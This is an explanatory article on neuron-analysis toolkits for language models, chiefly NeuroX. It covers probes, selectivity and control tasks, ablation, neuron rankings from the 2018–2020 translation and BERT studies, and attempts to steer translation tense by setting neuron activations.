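# Toolkits for analysing neurons in neural networks: NeuroX, its successors, and what their outputs show

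## What these toolkits measure inside a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, using numbers (weights) adjusted by training rather than rules written by a person. Anyone who runs one on their own machine can look at every intermediate number, but it is hard to say how any of those numbers relates to the network's behaviour. Toolkits for neuron analysis are software libraries that help with this. They record the intermediate numbers while the network processes text, then rank, label or alter individual units (neurons). One of the earliest is NeuroX, developed by a group centred on the Qatar Computing Research Institute. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes the toolkit's typical output as a ranking of a model's neurons by their importance for some property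 of words, such as being a noun.

Whether a ranking like that explains the model depends on which numbers the tool recorded and what it did with them.

### One sentence inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. BERT, a transformer from 2018, is tiny by 2026 standards, but much of the work with NeuroX used similar models, and BERT's dimensions are easy to follow. Suppose BERT receives the sentence "Mauritians bought the house".

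The first step splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The default vocabulary in Hugging Face's *BERT* documentation has 30,522 entries. Common words such as "bought" have their own entry, but rare words are split into several tokens. Dalvi and colleagues show BERT splitting "Mauritians" into "ma", "uri", "tian" and "s", while GPT-2, another early transformer, splits it into "M", "aur", "it" and "ians". BERT also adds a marker at the start and end of the text, so these four words become nine tokens.

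BERT then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds information about the token's position. Twelve layers follow. Each layer takes in nine vectors and passes on nine vectors of the same length, and each has two main blocks. The attention block mixes information between positions, so that the vector at "bought" can come to reflect who did the buying. The other block, which the literature calls the feed-forward network or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for non-specialists, each adds its result to what was already there, and information accumulates from layer to layer. For one token, with *x* as the vector that enters the layer:

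*x*_mid = *x* + attention(*x* and the vectors at the other positions)

*x*_out = *x*_mid + MLP(*x*_mid)

The vector *x*_out is the **layer output**, the representation that the layer assigns to the token. Researchers often call this running sum the residual stream. (The two lines leave out a rescaling step, which BERT and other early transformers apply after each addition.)

The MLP block has an inside of its own. In BERT it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each of these separately, and projects the result back down to 768. A ratio of four to one is typical, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The 3,072 numbers after the nonlinearity are the **MLP activations**. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block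 as a sum over its units:

MLP(*x*) = *n*₁*v*₁ + *n*₂*v*₂ + …, where *n*ᵤ = *g*(*k*ᵤ · *x*)

Each unit *u* has an input vector *k*ᵤ, which determines what activates it, and an output vector *v*ᵤ, which it adds to the running sum in proportion to its activation *n*ᵤ. The function *g* is the nonlinearity. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the interpretation of *k*ᵤ as a pattern detector and conjectured that *v*ᵤ represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Many newer models use a gated version, which multiplies two projections of the input together before projecting the result back down to the layer's width.

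A small example shows how the two sets of numbers relate. The layer is two numbers wide, its MLP has three units, and *g* turns negative values into zero. The MLP receives the vector (1, 2).

| Unit | Input vector *k* | *k* · *x* | Activation *n* | Output vector *v* | Contribution *n* × *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
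| 3 | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 | (5, 5) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (1, 1), so the layer output is (1, 2) + (1, 1) = (2, 3). Its first coordinate, 2, is the original 1, plus 2 from the first unit, minus 1 from the second, and these three terms cannot be recovered from the 2 alone.

### Two things called a neuron

The word "neuron" can refer to either kind of number. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey by the NeuroX group, uses it for a single dimension of any component's output, such as each of the 768 neurons in a BERT layer. Ferrando and colleagues reserve it for values after a nonlinearity and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". Some papers use the word more broadly. For example, *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also applies it to rows and columns of the attention block's weight matrices, which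 are weights rather than activations.

The tools also differ in which values they call neurons. By default, NeuroX reads layer outputs from models in Hugging Face's transformers library. In Ecco, an open-source library for exploring language models (Alammar, 2021), a neuron is one of the 3,072 units inside each of BERT's MLP blocks. TransformerLens, a library for recording and editing activations, stores both kinds of value under separate names. The difference is easy to miss because "neuron 624 of layer 9" is a valid address under either convention but refers to a different value in each. For one token, BERT's twelve layers have 9,216 layer-output neurons and 36,864 MLP neurons.

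The two kinds are likely to behave differently because the nonlinearity acts on each MLP activation separately, which ties the computation to those coordinates. Where there is no such function, one could rotate the whole vector and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the model's output. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual MLP neurons are more likely to mean something on their own. Experiments in 2026 re-examined how far this holds in practice.

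### Recording activations with a hook

Programs usually record values from the middle of a computation with a hook, a function that the user attaches to part of the model and that the framework calls each time that part has run. The framework passes the part's output to the hook, which can copy it to memory or return a different array of the same shape for the model to use instead. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* documents both uses. TransformerLens builds on the hooks of PyTorch, a standard framework for neural networks, and mainly adds a name for every position, so that a user can request "the residual stream after block 5" without knowing how the model's code is organised.

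By default, NeuroX doesn't need hooks, because Hugging Face's library returns layer outputs on request. In NeuroX's source code, the extractor receives 13 sets of vectors for a model of BERT's size: one from the embedding step and one from each layer. For the example sentence, that is 13 × 9 × 768 = 89,856 numbers. The extractor then drops the two markers and reduces each word to one vector, because linguists label words rather than fragments. By default it keeps the last fragment's vector, so the vector at "s" represents "Mauritians", but the user can choose the first fragment or the average. This leaves 13 × 4 × 768 = 39,936 numbers. For other parts of a PyTorch model, NeuroX has a more general extractor that lists all components and saves the ones the user selects.

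### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives an example with an imaginary three-neuron model: researchers run it on many texts about cats, average the activations, and get (0.8, 0, 0.35), which they treat as the direction for "cat". A new token with activations (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.70 along that direction, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15. Most probes learn their weights from labelled examples rather than from an average, but they calculate the score in the same way. Both methods depend on the texts used, so if the researchers collected only texts about pet cats, the direction may fail on zoology texts about cats.

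A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network encodes the concept, because the probe may have memorised which words go with which label. The usual safeguard is a control task with random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A claim about how well a layer encodes part of speech means little without knowing which vector the tool read and which score it reports, as Alammar's experiment with Ecco shows. Alammar took 10,000 tokens of English text with part-of-speech labels, trained linear probes on two-thirds of them, and tested on the rest, once with BERT's layer outputs and once with its MLP activations. On the raw embeddings, before any layer had run, the probe reached 87.6% accuracy. Its selectivity, which is its accuracy minus that of a probe trained on random labels, was only 6.1 points. The random-label probe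 must therefore have scored about 81.5%, so memorising could account for most of the apparent success. In layer 3 (counting from zero), the probe was more accurate on the layer output (94.7%) than on the MLP activations (84.7%), but its selectivity was lower (23.9 points against 34.6).

### Ablation

Unlike a probe, ablation changes the model. A hook sets one or more activations to zero, or to their average over a set of texts, and the experimenter compares the output with that of a normal run. In the miniature layer above, setting the second MLP unit to zero removes its contribution of (−1, 1), which changes both coordinates of the layer output, from (2, 3) to (3, 2). Setting the first layer-output coordinate to zero instead gives (0, 3). A report might describe either of these different experiments as "ablating a neuron".

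The value that replaces a neuron's activation also affects the result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use averages for their main results. They note that zeros are simpler but can put the model in a state it never enters in ordinary use. A large effect may then come from that unusual state rather than from the neuron's role. Removing a neuron can also understate its role, because networks store much of their information redundantly. The output may hardly change when one neuron is removed, even if that neuron normally contributes.

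Testing groups of neurons would deal with the redundancy, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Ablating BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons one at a time takes 36,864 runs for a single input, and testing every pair would take about 679 million. Sajjad and colleagues point out that searching all combinations is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known, and that the practical alternatives are approximations that can miss the right group.

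NeuroX's ablation module removes neurons from the probe's input and measures how far the probe's accuracy drops. This differs from ablating neurons in the language model itself, which never runs with altered activations here. The result therefore gives information about the probe and the neuron ranking, but doesn't show whether the model's output depends on those neurons.

### Three questions that need different evidence

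People bring at least three questions to these tools, and it is easy to take an answer to one for an answer to another.

To find which neurons carry information about a concept, the user starts from the concept, such as "past-tense verb", and gets a list of neurons. The list can come from a probe or from a simpler statistic that compares a neuron's activation on words with and without the property. NeuroX mostly works this way, and its first version used the weights of a linear probe to rank neurons.

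Toolkits can also identify which neurons affect a given output, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Ablation measures this effect directly but needs a separate run for every neuron. Attribution methods avoid those runs by estimating the effect from gradients, the rates at which the output would change with each activation. Neither method identifies the concept a neuron represents, which Sajjad and colleagues list as a limitation of attribution.

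To describe what a given neuron responds to, the user usually collects the words or passages on which it is most active. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. A list of top words can fit more than one description. The NeuroX paper gives one layer-output neuron of the model XLNet the label "third person singular" verb, and its top words are "achieves", "drops", "installments", "steps", "lapses" and "refunds". "Installments" is not a verb, but all six words end in -s, so on this evidence "ends in -s" is at least as good a label.

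### What an explanation adds to a correlation

Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the methods in NeuroX rely on correlations between neurons and input, and that whether the results reflect what the model uses is an open problem for the whole field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of evidence supports, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier layer may represent something else, such as an alarming topic, that influences both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention works on the prompts tested,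 but other mechanisms may also be involved, and the intervention may not work on a new kind of attack. A claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt is stronger still, and hard to verify for interventions nobody ran.

For a neuron, this means that the explanation should predict what happens when someone changes the neuron, and should hold on text that wasn't used to produce the explanation. For the XLNet neuron, new text with many plural nouns would distinguish the two labels, because "ends in -s" predicts high activation on "the houses" and "third person singular verb" does not. If the verb label passes this test, ablating the neuron should disturb predictions that depend on whether a verb is singular and leave most others unchanged.

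The two demands are independent. A label may predict a neuron's activations very well on fresh text even though ablating the neuron has no effect, because a later layer may cancel its signal. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes this possibility for strongly active units in general. A neuron whose removal reliably damages the output may respond to too varied a mixture of things for any short label to fit.

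## The first NeuroX, 2018–2020: ranking neurons with a linear classifier

The first NeuroX (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2019) was a graphical application rather than a programming library, and its developers built it with machine translation in mind. The user loaded one or more trained models, and the application recorded their activations and ranked their neurons. It displayed the ranked list along with a source text and its translation. Selecting a neuron showed the words on which it was most active and its activation on each word of a test text. The user could then set the neuron to zero or another value and see how the translation and the model's overall score changed. This ablation altered the translation model itself, whereas the ablation module in the later Python library alters only a probe's input.

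The application offered three kinds of ranking. The simplest uses a single model and orders neurons by a statistic such as the variance of their activations. The second, cross-model analysis, compares several models trained separately for the same task. The third, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, starts from words labelled with properties such as part of speech. This method became the basis of the library. NeuroX's project page still lists the application, now called Model Explorer.

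Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, set out the second and third methods and tested them on LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common design for translation before transformers replaced them. An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector after each word. In a translation model, one LSTM (the encoder) reads the source sentence, and another (the decoder) writes the translation using the encoder's vectors. The encoder had two layers, each reading the sentence in both directions with 500 neurons per direction, for a total of 2,000 neurons. LSTMs have no MLP blocks, so all of these neurons are entries in the layers' output vectors. The group trained translation models for English and French on United Nations documents and for German to English on data from a translation evaluation campaign. They also trained LSTM language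 models, which predict the next word, on the source side of the same texts.

### From activations to a ranked list

Linguistic Correlation Analysis begins with sentences in which every word has a label. Dalvi and colleagues took 20,000 random sentences from the translation training data and labelled the words with standard tagging programs, so the labels contain those programs' errors. They then ran each sentence through the trained network, which the method never changes, and stored the 2,000 activations at each word.

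The next step is to train a linear probe on these activations, in this case a logistic regression classifier. It has one weight for every pair of neuron and label. For a word with activations *z*, the score of label *l* is the weighted sum θ_*l* · *z*, and the classifier turns the scores into probabilities:

P(*l* | *x*) = exp(θ_*l* · *z*) / Σ_*l′* exp(θ_*l′* · *z*)

Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss:

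L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(*l*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is large when the classifier gives the correct labels a low probability. The other two penalise the size of the weights. The L1 term adds up their absolute values, and the L2 term adds up their squares. Statisticians call the combination of these two penalties an elastic net.

The two penalties matter because many neurons in a network carry overlapping information, and the classifier could make the same predictions with many different sets of weights. Suppose that two neurons carry exactly the same signal, but the second one's activations are half as large. The weights (1, 0), (0.8, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.2) then all lead to the same predictions, because in each case the first weight plus half of the second is 1. The penalties differ:

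| Weights | L1 term | L2 term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 1.10 | 0.85 | 1.95 |

With the L1 term alone, the solution with the smallest penalty is (1, 0), which drops the second neuron. With the L2 term alone it is (0.8, 0.4), which spreads the weight over both. With equal amounts of each it is (0.9, 0.2). Dalvi and colleagues wanted this compromise because they expected some properties to be encoded in single neurons and others in groups. The example also shows a limit of reading importance from weights, because the second neuron gets a far smaller weight than the first although both carry the same information.

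The researcher sets the strengths of the two penalties, λ₁ and λ₂. For English parts of speech, the classifier reached 94.0% accuracy without any penalty. An L1 penalty of 0.001 lowered this to 82.8%, and one of 0.01 to 47.7%, while L2 penalties of the same sizes lowered it by only 0.3 and 2.7 points. Dalvi and colleagues chose 0.00001 for both, which reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points, and kept that value for every language and task. In the later NeuroX Python library, both penalties default to zero, so a user who wants an elastic net has to set them.

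NeuroX ranks neurons for a single label by the absolute value of their weights. The sign doesn't matter, since a neuron that is strongly negative on verbs is as informative as one that is strongly positive.

Combining the lists for all labels is harder, because some labels may have generally larger weights than others. The ranking algorithm therefore adds up the absolute weights for each label, which gives that label's weight mass, and selects the top neurons that together make up *p* percent of it. It starts with a small *p* and lists every neuron selected for any label. It then raises *p* a little, appends the newly selected neurons, and repeats until *p* reaches 100 and every neuron is ranked.

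Take four neurons and two labels:

| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Weight for "verb" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.00 |
| C | −0.15 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Weight mass | 1.00 | 5.00 |

At 50%, A is added to the list for "noun", with half of that label's mass, and D is added for "verb", with 60%. At 75%, B is added for both labels. C is added last, at 100%. Sorting the neurons by their largest absolute weight would have given the order D, B, C, A, with the best noun neuron last.

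Every label contributes its top neuron in the first round, so a task with 40 labels can add up to 40 neurons to the overall list at once. Because the published algorithm doesn't specify an order among them, a neuron's exact rank near the top of that list means little. The lists for individual labels don't have this problem.

### Is the classifier any good?

The weights are worth reading only if the classifier has learned something from the activations. Dalvi and colleagues compared it with a baseline that uses no network and gives each word its most frequent label in the training data, or the most common label overall if the word is unknown. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the difference from the baseline in brackets.

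| Task | Baseline | Translation model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| French parts of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 (+0.4) | 92.4 (−0.4) |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 (−1.5) | 90.1 (+0.6) |
| English parts of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 (+1.9) | 92.9 (+1.3) |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 (+5.9) | 86.0 (+1.8) |
| German parts of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 (+4.3) | 92.3 (+3.0) |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 (+3.6) | 86.5 (+2.8) |

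The paper's text mentions only one case in which the classifier fails to beat the baseline, French parts of speech with the language model. Its figures also show the classifier trained on the translation model scoring 1.5 points below the baseline on French morphology (fine-grained labels such as "future tense, third person singular"). This is unlikely to be a misprint, as the supplementary tables repeat the 88.0.

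Dalvi and colleagues conclude that the neurons contain enough information to predict these properties. That seems fair for German and for the English semantic tags, where the classifier trained on the translation model makes 22% to 40% fewer errors than the baseline. The conclusion is harder to accept for French. The baseline uses only the identity of each word, so a classifier that does no better may have learned mainly to recognise words from their activations. Its top neurons would then be those that help to identify common words, whether or not they relate to grammar. A control task with random labels would have helped to distinguish word recognition from grammatical information, but the paper has none. The group added one in 2020.

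### Removing neurons from the classifier

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom neurons and set the rest to zero in the test data. They also trained a new classifier from scratch on the selected neurons. For English parts of speech in the translation model, where the full classifier scores 93.5%, the results were:

| Test | Top 10% | Bottom 10% | Top 20% | Bottom 20% |
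|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same classifier, other neurons at zero | 69.8 | 15.8 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| New classifier on these neurons only | 89.1 | 80.6 | 91.2 | 87.2 |

The result in the first row was almost inevitable, so it is less impressive than it looks. Neurons rank at the bottom because the classifier gives them tiny weights, and a classifier left with only its tiny weights will perform badly. The result confirms that the ranking matches the classifier.

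The second row shows that the 200 neurons ranked least important are enough for a new classifier to label four words in five correctly. The top 200 do 8.5 points better, so the ranking has some value. But information about parts of speech is clearly available throughout the encoder, and a low rank doesn't mean a neuron lacks it. Neither group beats the 91.6% baseline, and even the top 400 neurons fall just short of it.

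In the language models, the top 10% of neurons beat the bottom 10% by an average of 25.5 points across the properties after retraining, compared with 12.8 in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suspect that translation models spread information more evenly across their neurons. They also point out that their language models process text in only one direction and their translation encoders in both, which could by itself explain the difference.

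### How many neurons a category takes

The group also counted how many neurons each label needed to make up 25% of its weight mass. Open-class categories, which readily accept new words, needed more neurons than closed-class categories, which have a short, fixed list of members. Nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen, and names of locations were similarly spread out. Adverbs such as "where" and "how", German postpositions and the full stop needed fewer than ten each, and the names of the months needed only a couple.

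All forms of adjectives shared some neurons, while comparatives and superlatives had additional ones of their own. In French, a single neuron for the future tense under the coarse labels corresponded to several neurons for particular persons and numbers under the fine-grained labels. Dalvi and colleagues interpret these patterns as showing that the model recognises a hierarchy of linguistic properties.

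The difference between open and closed classes may have a simpler explanation. There are twelve months and many thousands of nouns, so a classifier that merely recognises individual words would also need fewer neurons for months than for nouns. The number of neurons measures how widely the classifier spreads its weights, which depends on the penalties as well as on the network.

The application's word lists give a more direct impression of single neurons. One encoder neuron in the English–French model was most active on "August", "July", "January" and other months, but "presidential" was also among its top ten words. Another neuron's top words included "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", but also "whether" and "appeal". "Month" and "negation" are therefore reasonable but inexact labels for these neurons.

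### Ranking neurons without labels

A method that starts from labels can't find anything the labels don't cover. Cross-model correlation analysis avoids this by comparing models with each other. It rests on the assumption that when several separately trained models all develop a neuron with the same pattern of activity, the task probably calls for it. Dalvi and colleagues divided each set of training sentences into three, trained a model on each part, and ran the models on the same text. The score of neuron *j* in model *i* is its best match in any other model:

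score(M*ᵢⱼ*) = max ρ(M*ᵢⱼ*, M*ᵢ′ⱼ′*), over all models *i′* ≠ *i* and all their neurons *j′*

M*ᵢⱼ* is the list of the neuron's activations over all words of the text, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. The correlation is 1 when two lists rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls exactly in step with the other's rise. A neuron's position in its model is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one model may well match neuron 431 in another.

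A companion paper, *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2019), uses the absolute value of ρ instead. This makes sense because a neuron's sign is also arbitrary. In the paper's experiments, a neuron that distinguished past from present tense in an English–Arabic model had its closest match in an English–French model, with a correlation of −0.69. Using ρ itself would have missed that match.

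The group tested this ranking differently, on the translation models themselves. They measured the effect in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation overlaps with a human one. Zeroing the top 50 of the 2,000 encoder neurons lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with half a point for the bottom 50. Rankings by variance or by distance from the mean, which need only one model, shared less than 10% of their top 50 neurons with the cross-model ranking. Zeroing neurons in those orders lowered BLEU less.

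Dalvi and colleagues then ablated neurons in the order given by Linguistic Correlation Analysis. This harmed translation less than ablating from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than ablating from the bottom. So the neurons that best predict parts of speech are not, on the whole, the ones that translation depends on most. They had expected this, because the classifier ranks neurons for a task that the translation model was not trained to do. A list of "noun neurons" may therefore not explain how a model translates nouns. Later work examined in detail how the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses.

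The top cross-model neurons often respond to mundane properties. Bau and colleagues studied the 500 neurons in the top encoder layer of each of 18 models, three for each of five target languages and three that copied English. In one English–Spanish model, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 92% of the variance of the top neuron and 88% of the second. The third neuron detected conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Lower-ranked neurons responded to adjectives, plural nouns, text in brackets and the gender of the Spanish noun. The method also found a neuron that was active only on numbers at the start of a sentence, a property researchers would probably not have thought to label. This pattern fits the numbered paragraphs of UN documents.

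Training three models to analyse one takes a lot of compute, but it may not be necessary. When Bau and colleagues compared the English–Spanish model with earlier saved versions of itself, 34 of the top 50 neurons matched those found by comparing it with other models.

Other rankings didn't depend on one-to-one matches between neurons. One of these, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), looks for directions that two models have in common in their 500-number vectors, where a direction is a weighted mixture of neurons. Erasing the top five directions lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, while erasing the top 50 single neurons lowered it by 15 to 20. Much of the information the translation models needed was therefore spread over combinations of neurons, which a ranking of individual neurons can capture only indirectly.

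### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau and colleagues also tried to control the output, partly to address gender bias. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate had translated the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor", and the same sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". If a few neurons determine the gender of a translated word, setting their activations could correct such cases.

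The experiment needed sentences in which the researchers knew which source word corresponded to which word of the translation, and they used an alignment program for this. They first looked for the encoder neurons that best predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. Then they ran the encoder as usual, replaced the activation of those neurons at the chosen word, and let the decoder continue. The new value was

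α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the original property (say, past tense), μ₂ is its average for the desired one, and β sets the strength. With the formula in this form, β has to be negative. If the averages are −0.4 for past and 0.3 for present, β = −1 gives 0.3, exactly the present-tense average, and β = −2 overshoots to 1.0. An attempt counted as a success if the translated word had the desired property.

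| Change (English–Spanish model) | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number (singular or plural) | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Modifying one neuron out of 500 changed 820 of 1,225 past-tense verbs (67%) to the present and lowered BLEU by only 2 points, which was remarkable for its time. It shows that the decoder uses this neuron, which no probe could have shown. Only 85 of the verbs stayed in the past, but 311 ended up aligned with no tensed word. When the change was from present to past, this happened to 1,363 of 3,235 verbs. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success because the original tense is gone. One could also say that the intervention often disrupted the verb without producing the desired tense.

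Number and gender were much harder to control than tense, and changing more than five neurons didn't help. Four out of five attempts failed for gender, which was the application Bau and colleagues had in mind. They suspect that number and gender are distributed across more neurons than tense is.

They describe their examples of these interventions as cherry-picked. "The interested parties" normally becomes *Las partes interesadas* in Spanish. Setting one number neuron at "parties" to 0.125 produces *La parte interesada*, with article, noun and adjective all in the singular. Setting it to 0.5 produces *Gran útil* ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense.

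Turning "supported" into the present tense took an activation of 10 in Arabic, −20 in French and −50 in Chinese. An LSTM's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, so these values cannot occur in ordinary use, and the decoder's response to them may not reflect what the neuron normally does. Ablation to zero can also put a model in an unusual state, but zero is at least a value that these neurons can take. The procedure also lacks a control run in which other neurons receive equally large changes, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is specific to the tense neuron.

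The best tense neuron was positive on present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and negative on past-tense verbs, including irregular ones such as "held", which suggests that it reflects more than spelling. But it was also weakly positive on the nouns "videos" and "punishments", which also end in "s". Bau and colleagues found similar neurons in most of the translation models and argue that tense emerges in models that translate but not in those that copy. Two of the three copying models fit this claim, because their closest matches to the tense neuron could not predict tense. The third does not, because its closest match was that model's best tense neuron and had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, at most 1) of 0.51, about the same as in several of the translation models.

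### The same method on BERT and its relatives

By 2020 most research had moved to large pretrained models. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues applied Linguistic Correlation Analysis to BERT, XLNet and two versions of ELMo, the original LSTM and a transformer. They joined each model's layer outputs, including the embeddings, into one long vector per word (13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons for BERT). They then trained a single classifier on these vectors, so it weighted neurons from different layers against each other.

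They also automated the choice of penalties, which they had found cumbersome and error-prone to make by hand. For each pair of λ₁ and λ₂, they calculated

S = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_none − A_all)

A_top and A_bottom are the classifier's accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons active. A_none is its accuracy without penalties, and A_all is its accuracy with them. A high S means that the penalties separate the top neurons clearly from the bottom ones and reduce accuracy only slightly. Choosing the penalties by S weakens the group's main check on the ranking. That check also compares the top neurons with the bottom ones, so a large gap is to be expected when the penalties were chosen to produce one.

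The comparison with random neurons is more useful, because S does not involve random neurons. For parts of speech in BERT, the classifier scored 96.0% with all neurons, 90.2% with the top 20%, and 28.5% with a random 20%. On CCG supertagging, a much harder task that labels each word's role in the sentence structure, the top 20% scored 75.1% and a random 20% scored 71.1%. For complex syntax in BERT, the ranking was therefore barely better than random selection. XLNet's gap on this task was larger, at about 13 points.

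Durrani and colleagues next looked for the smallest set of top neurons on which a new classifier came within about half a point of the full one:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Phrase chunks | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
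| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

The smaller classifiers were also more selective than the full ones. For parts of speech in BERT, selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7 points, so at least part of what the classifier lost with the other 9,584 neurons was the capacity to memorise words. Other sets of neurons may work as well as the selected ones. Even the bottom 10% of an LSTM's neurons had earlier supported a decent classifier, so the result doesn't show that BERT encodes parts of speech in only 400 neurons.

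Some of the earlier patterns reappeared. Interjections and the word "to" needed few neurons in every model, and plural proper nouns needed many. Neurons for parts of speech came mostly from the lower layers and neurons for syntax from the higher ones, except in BERT, where they were spread over all layers. XLNet used largely separate neurons for different labels, while the other models reused neurons for several labels. This would make XLNet's neurons easier to label one at a time.

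All of these results concern the classifier. Unlike the translation experiments, the 2020 study did not alter activations inside BERT or the other models. Durrani and colleagues mention that this would be difficult, partly because zeroing a neuron in a lower layer also changes the neurons above it, including any the researcher wanted to keep. They also cite a comparison of pretrained models by John Wu and others from the same year, which found that different architectures have similar representations overall but different individual neurons. If so, one can learn little about XLNet's neurons from a ranked list for BERT, even when both models encode the same grammar.

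## Testing neuron rankings, 2019–2022: information encoded and information used

The early NeuroX work mostly judged a neuron ranking by the accuracy of a classifier given only the top-ranked neurons. That accuracy depends on what the neurons encode, how good the ranking is, and how much the classifier can learn by itself. It also doesn't show whether the language model uses any of the information. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups developed ways to separate these questions.

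### What a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control tasks on which selectivity is based. They draw a random label for each word type, such as "walk", and give it to all tokens of that type, meaning every occurrence of the word in a text, whatever the context. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising a word and remembering its label.

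Take a task with two labels and five test words, and suppose the training data contain the same words:

| Word in context | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| they *walk* | verb | noun |
| a long *walk* | noun | noun |
| the *dog* | noun | verb |
| a *dog* | noun | verb |
| they *sleep* | verb | verb |

A probe that can only recognise words must give both tokens of "walk" the same label. At best it gets four of the five real labels and all five control labels right, so its selectivity is 80 − 100 = −20 points. A probe that can only tell nouns from verbs in context gets all five real labels right. On the control task it does best by answering "verb" every time, which gets three of the five labels right, so its selectivity is 100 − 60 = 40 points. The two probes differ by 20 points in accuracy on the real task and by 60 points in selectivity.

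Hewitt and Liang ran the comparison on the first layer of ELMo with 45 part-of-speech labels:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on random labels, so it used almost all of its extra capacity to memorise. Linear probes, which NeuroX uses, memorise less, but this one still learned 71% of the random labels. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

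Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a network encodes a property. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe predict part of speech but is not itself a representation of part of speech.

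Low selectivity is a reason for caution, but the probe may still have learned something from the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how much information it takes to transmit both the probe and the labels.

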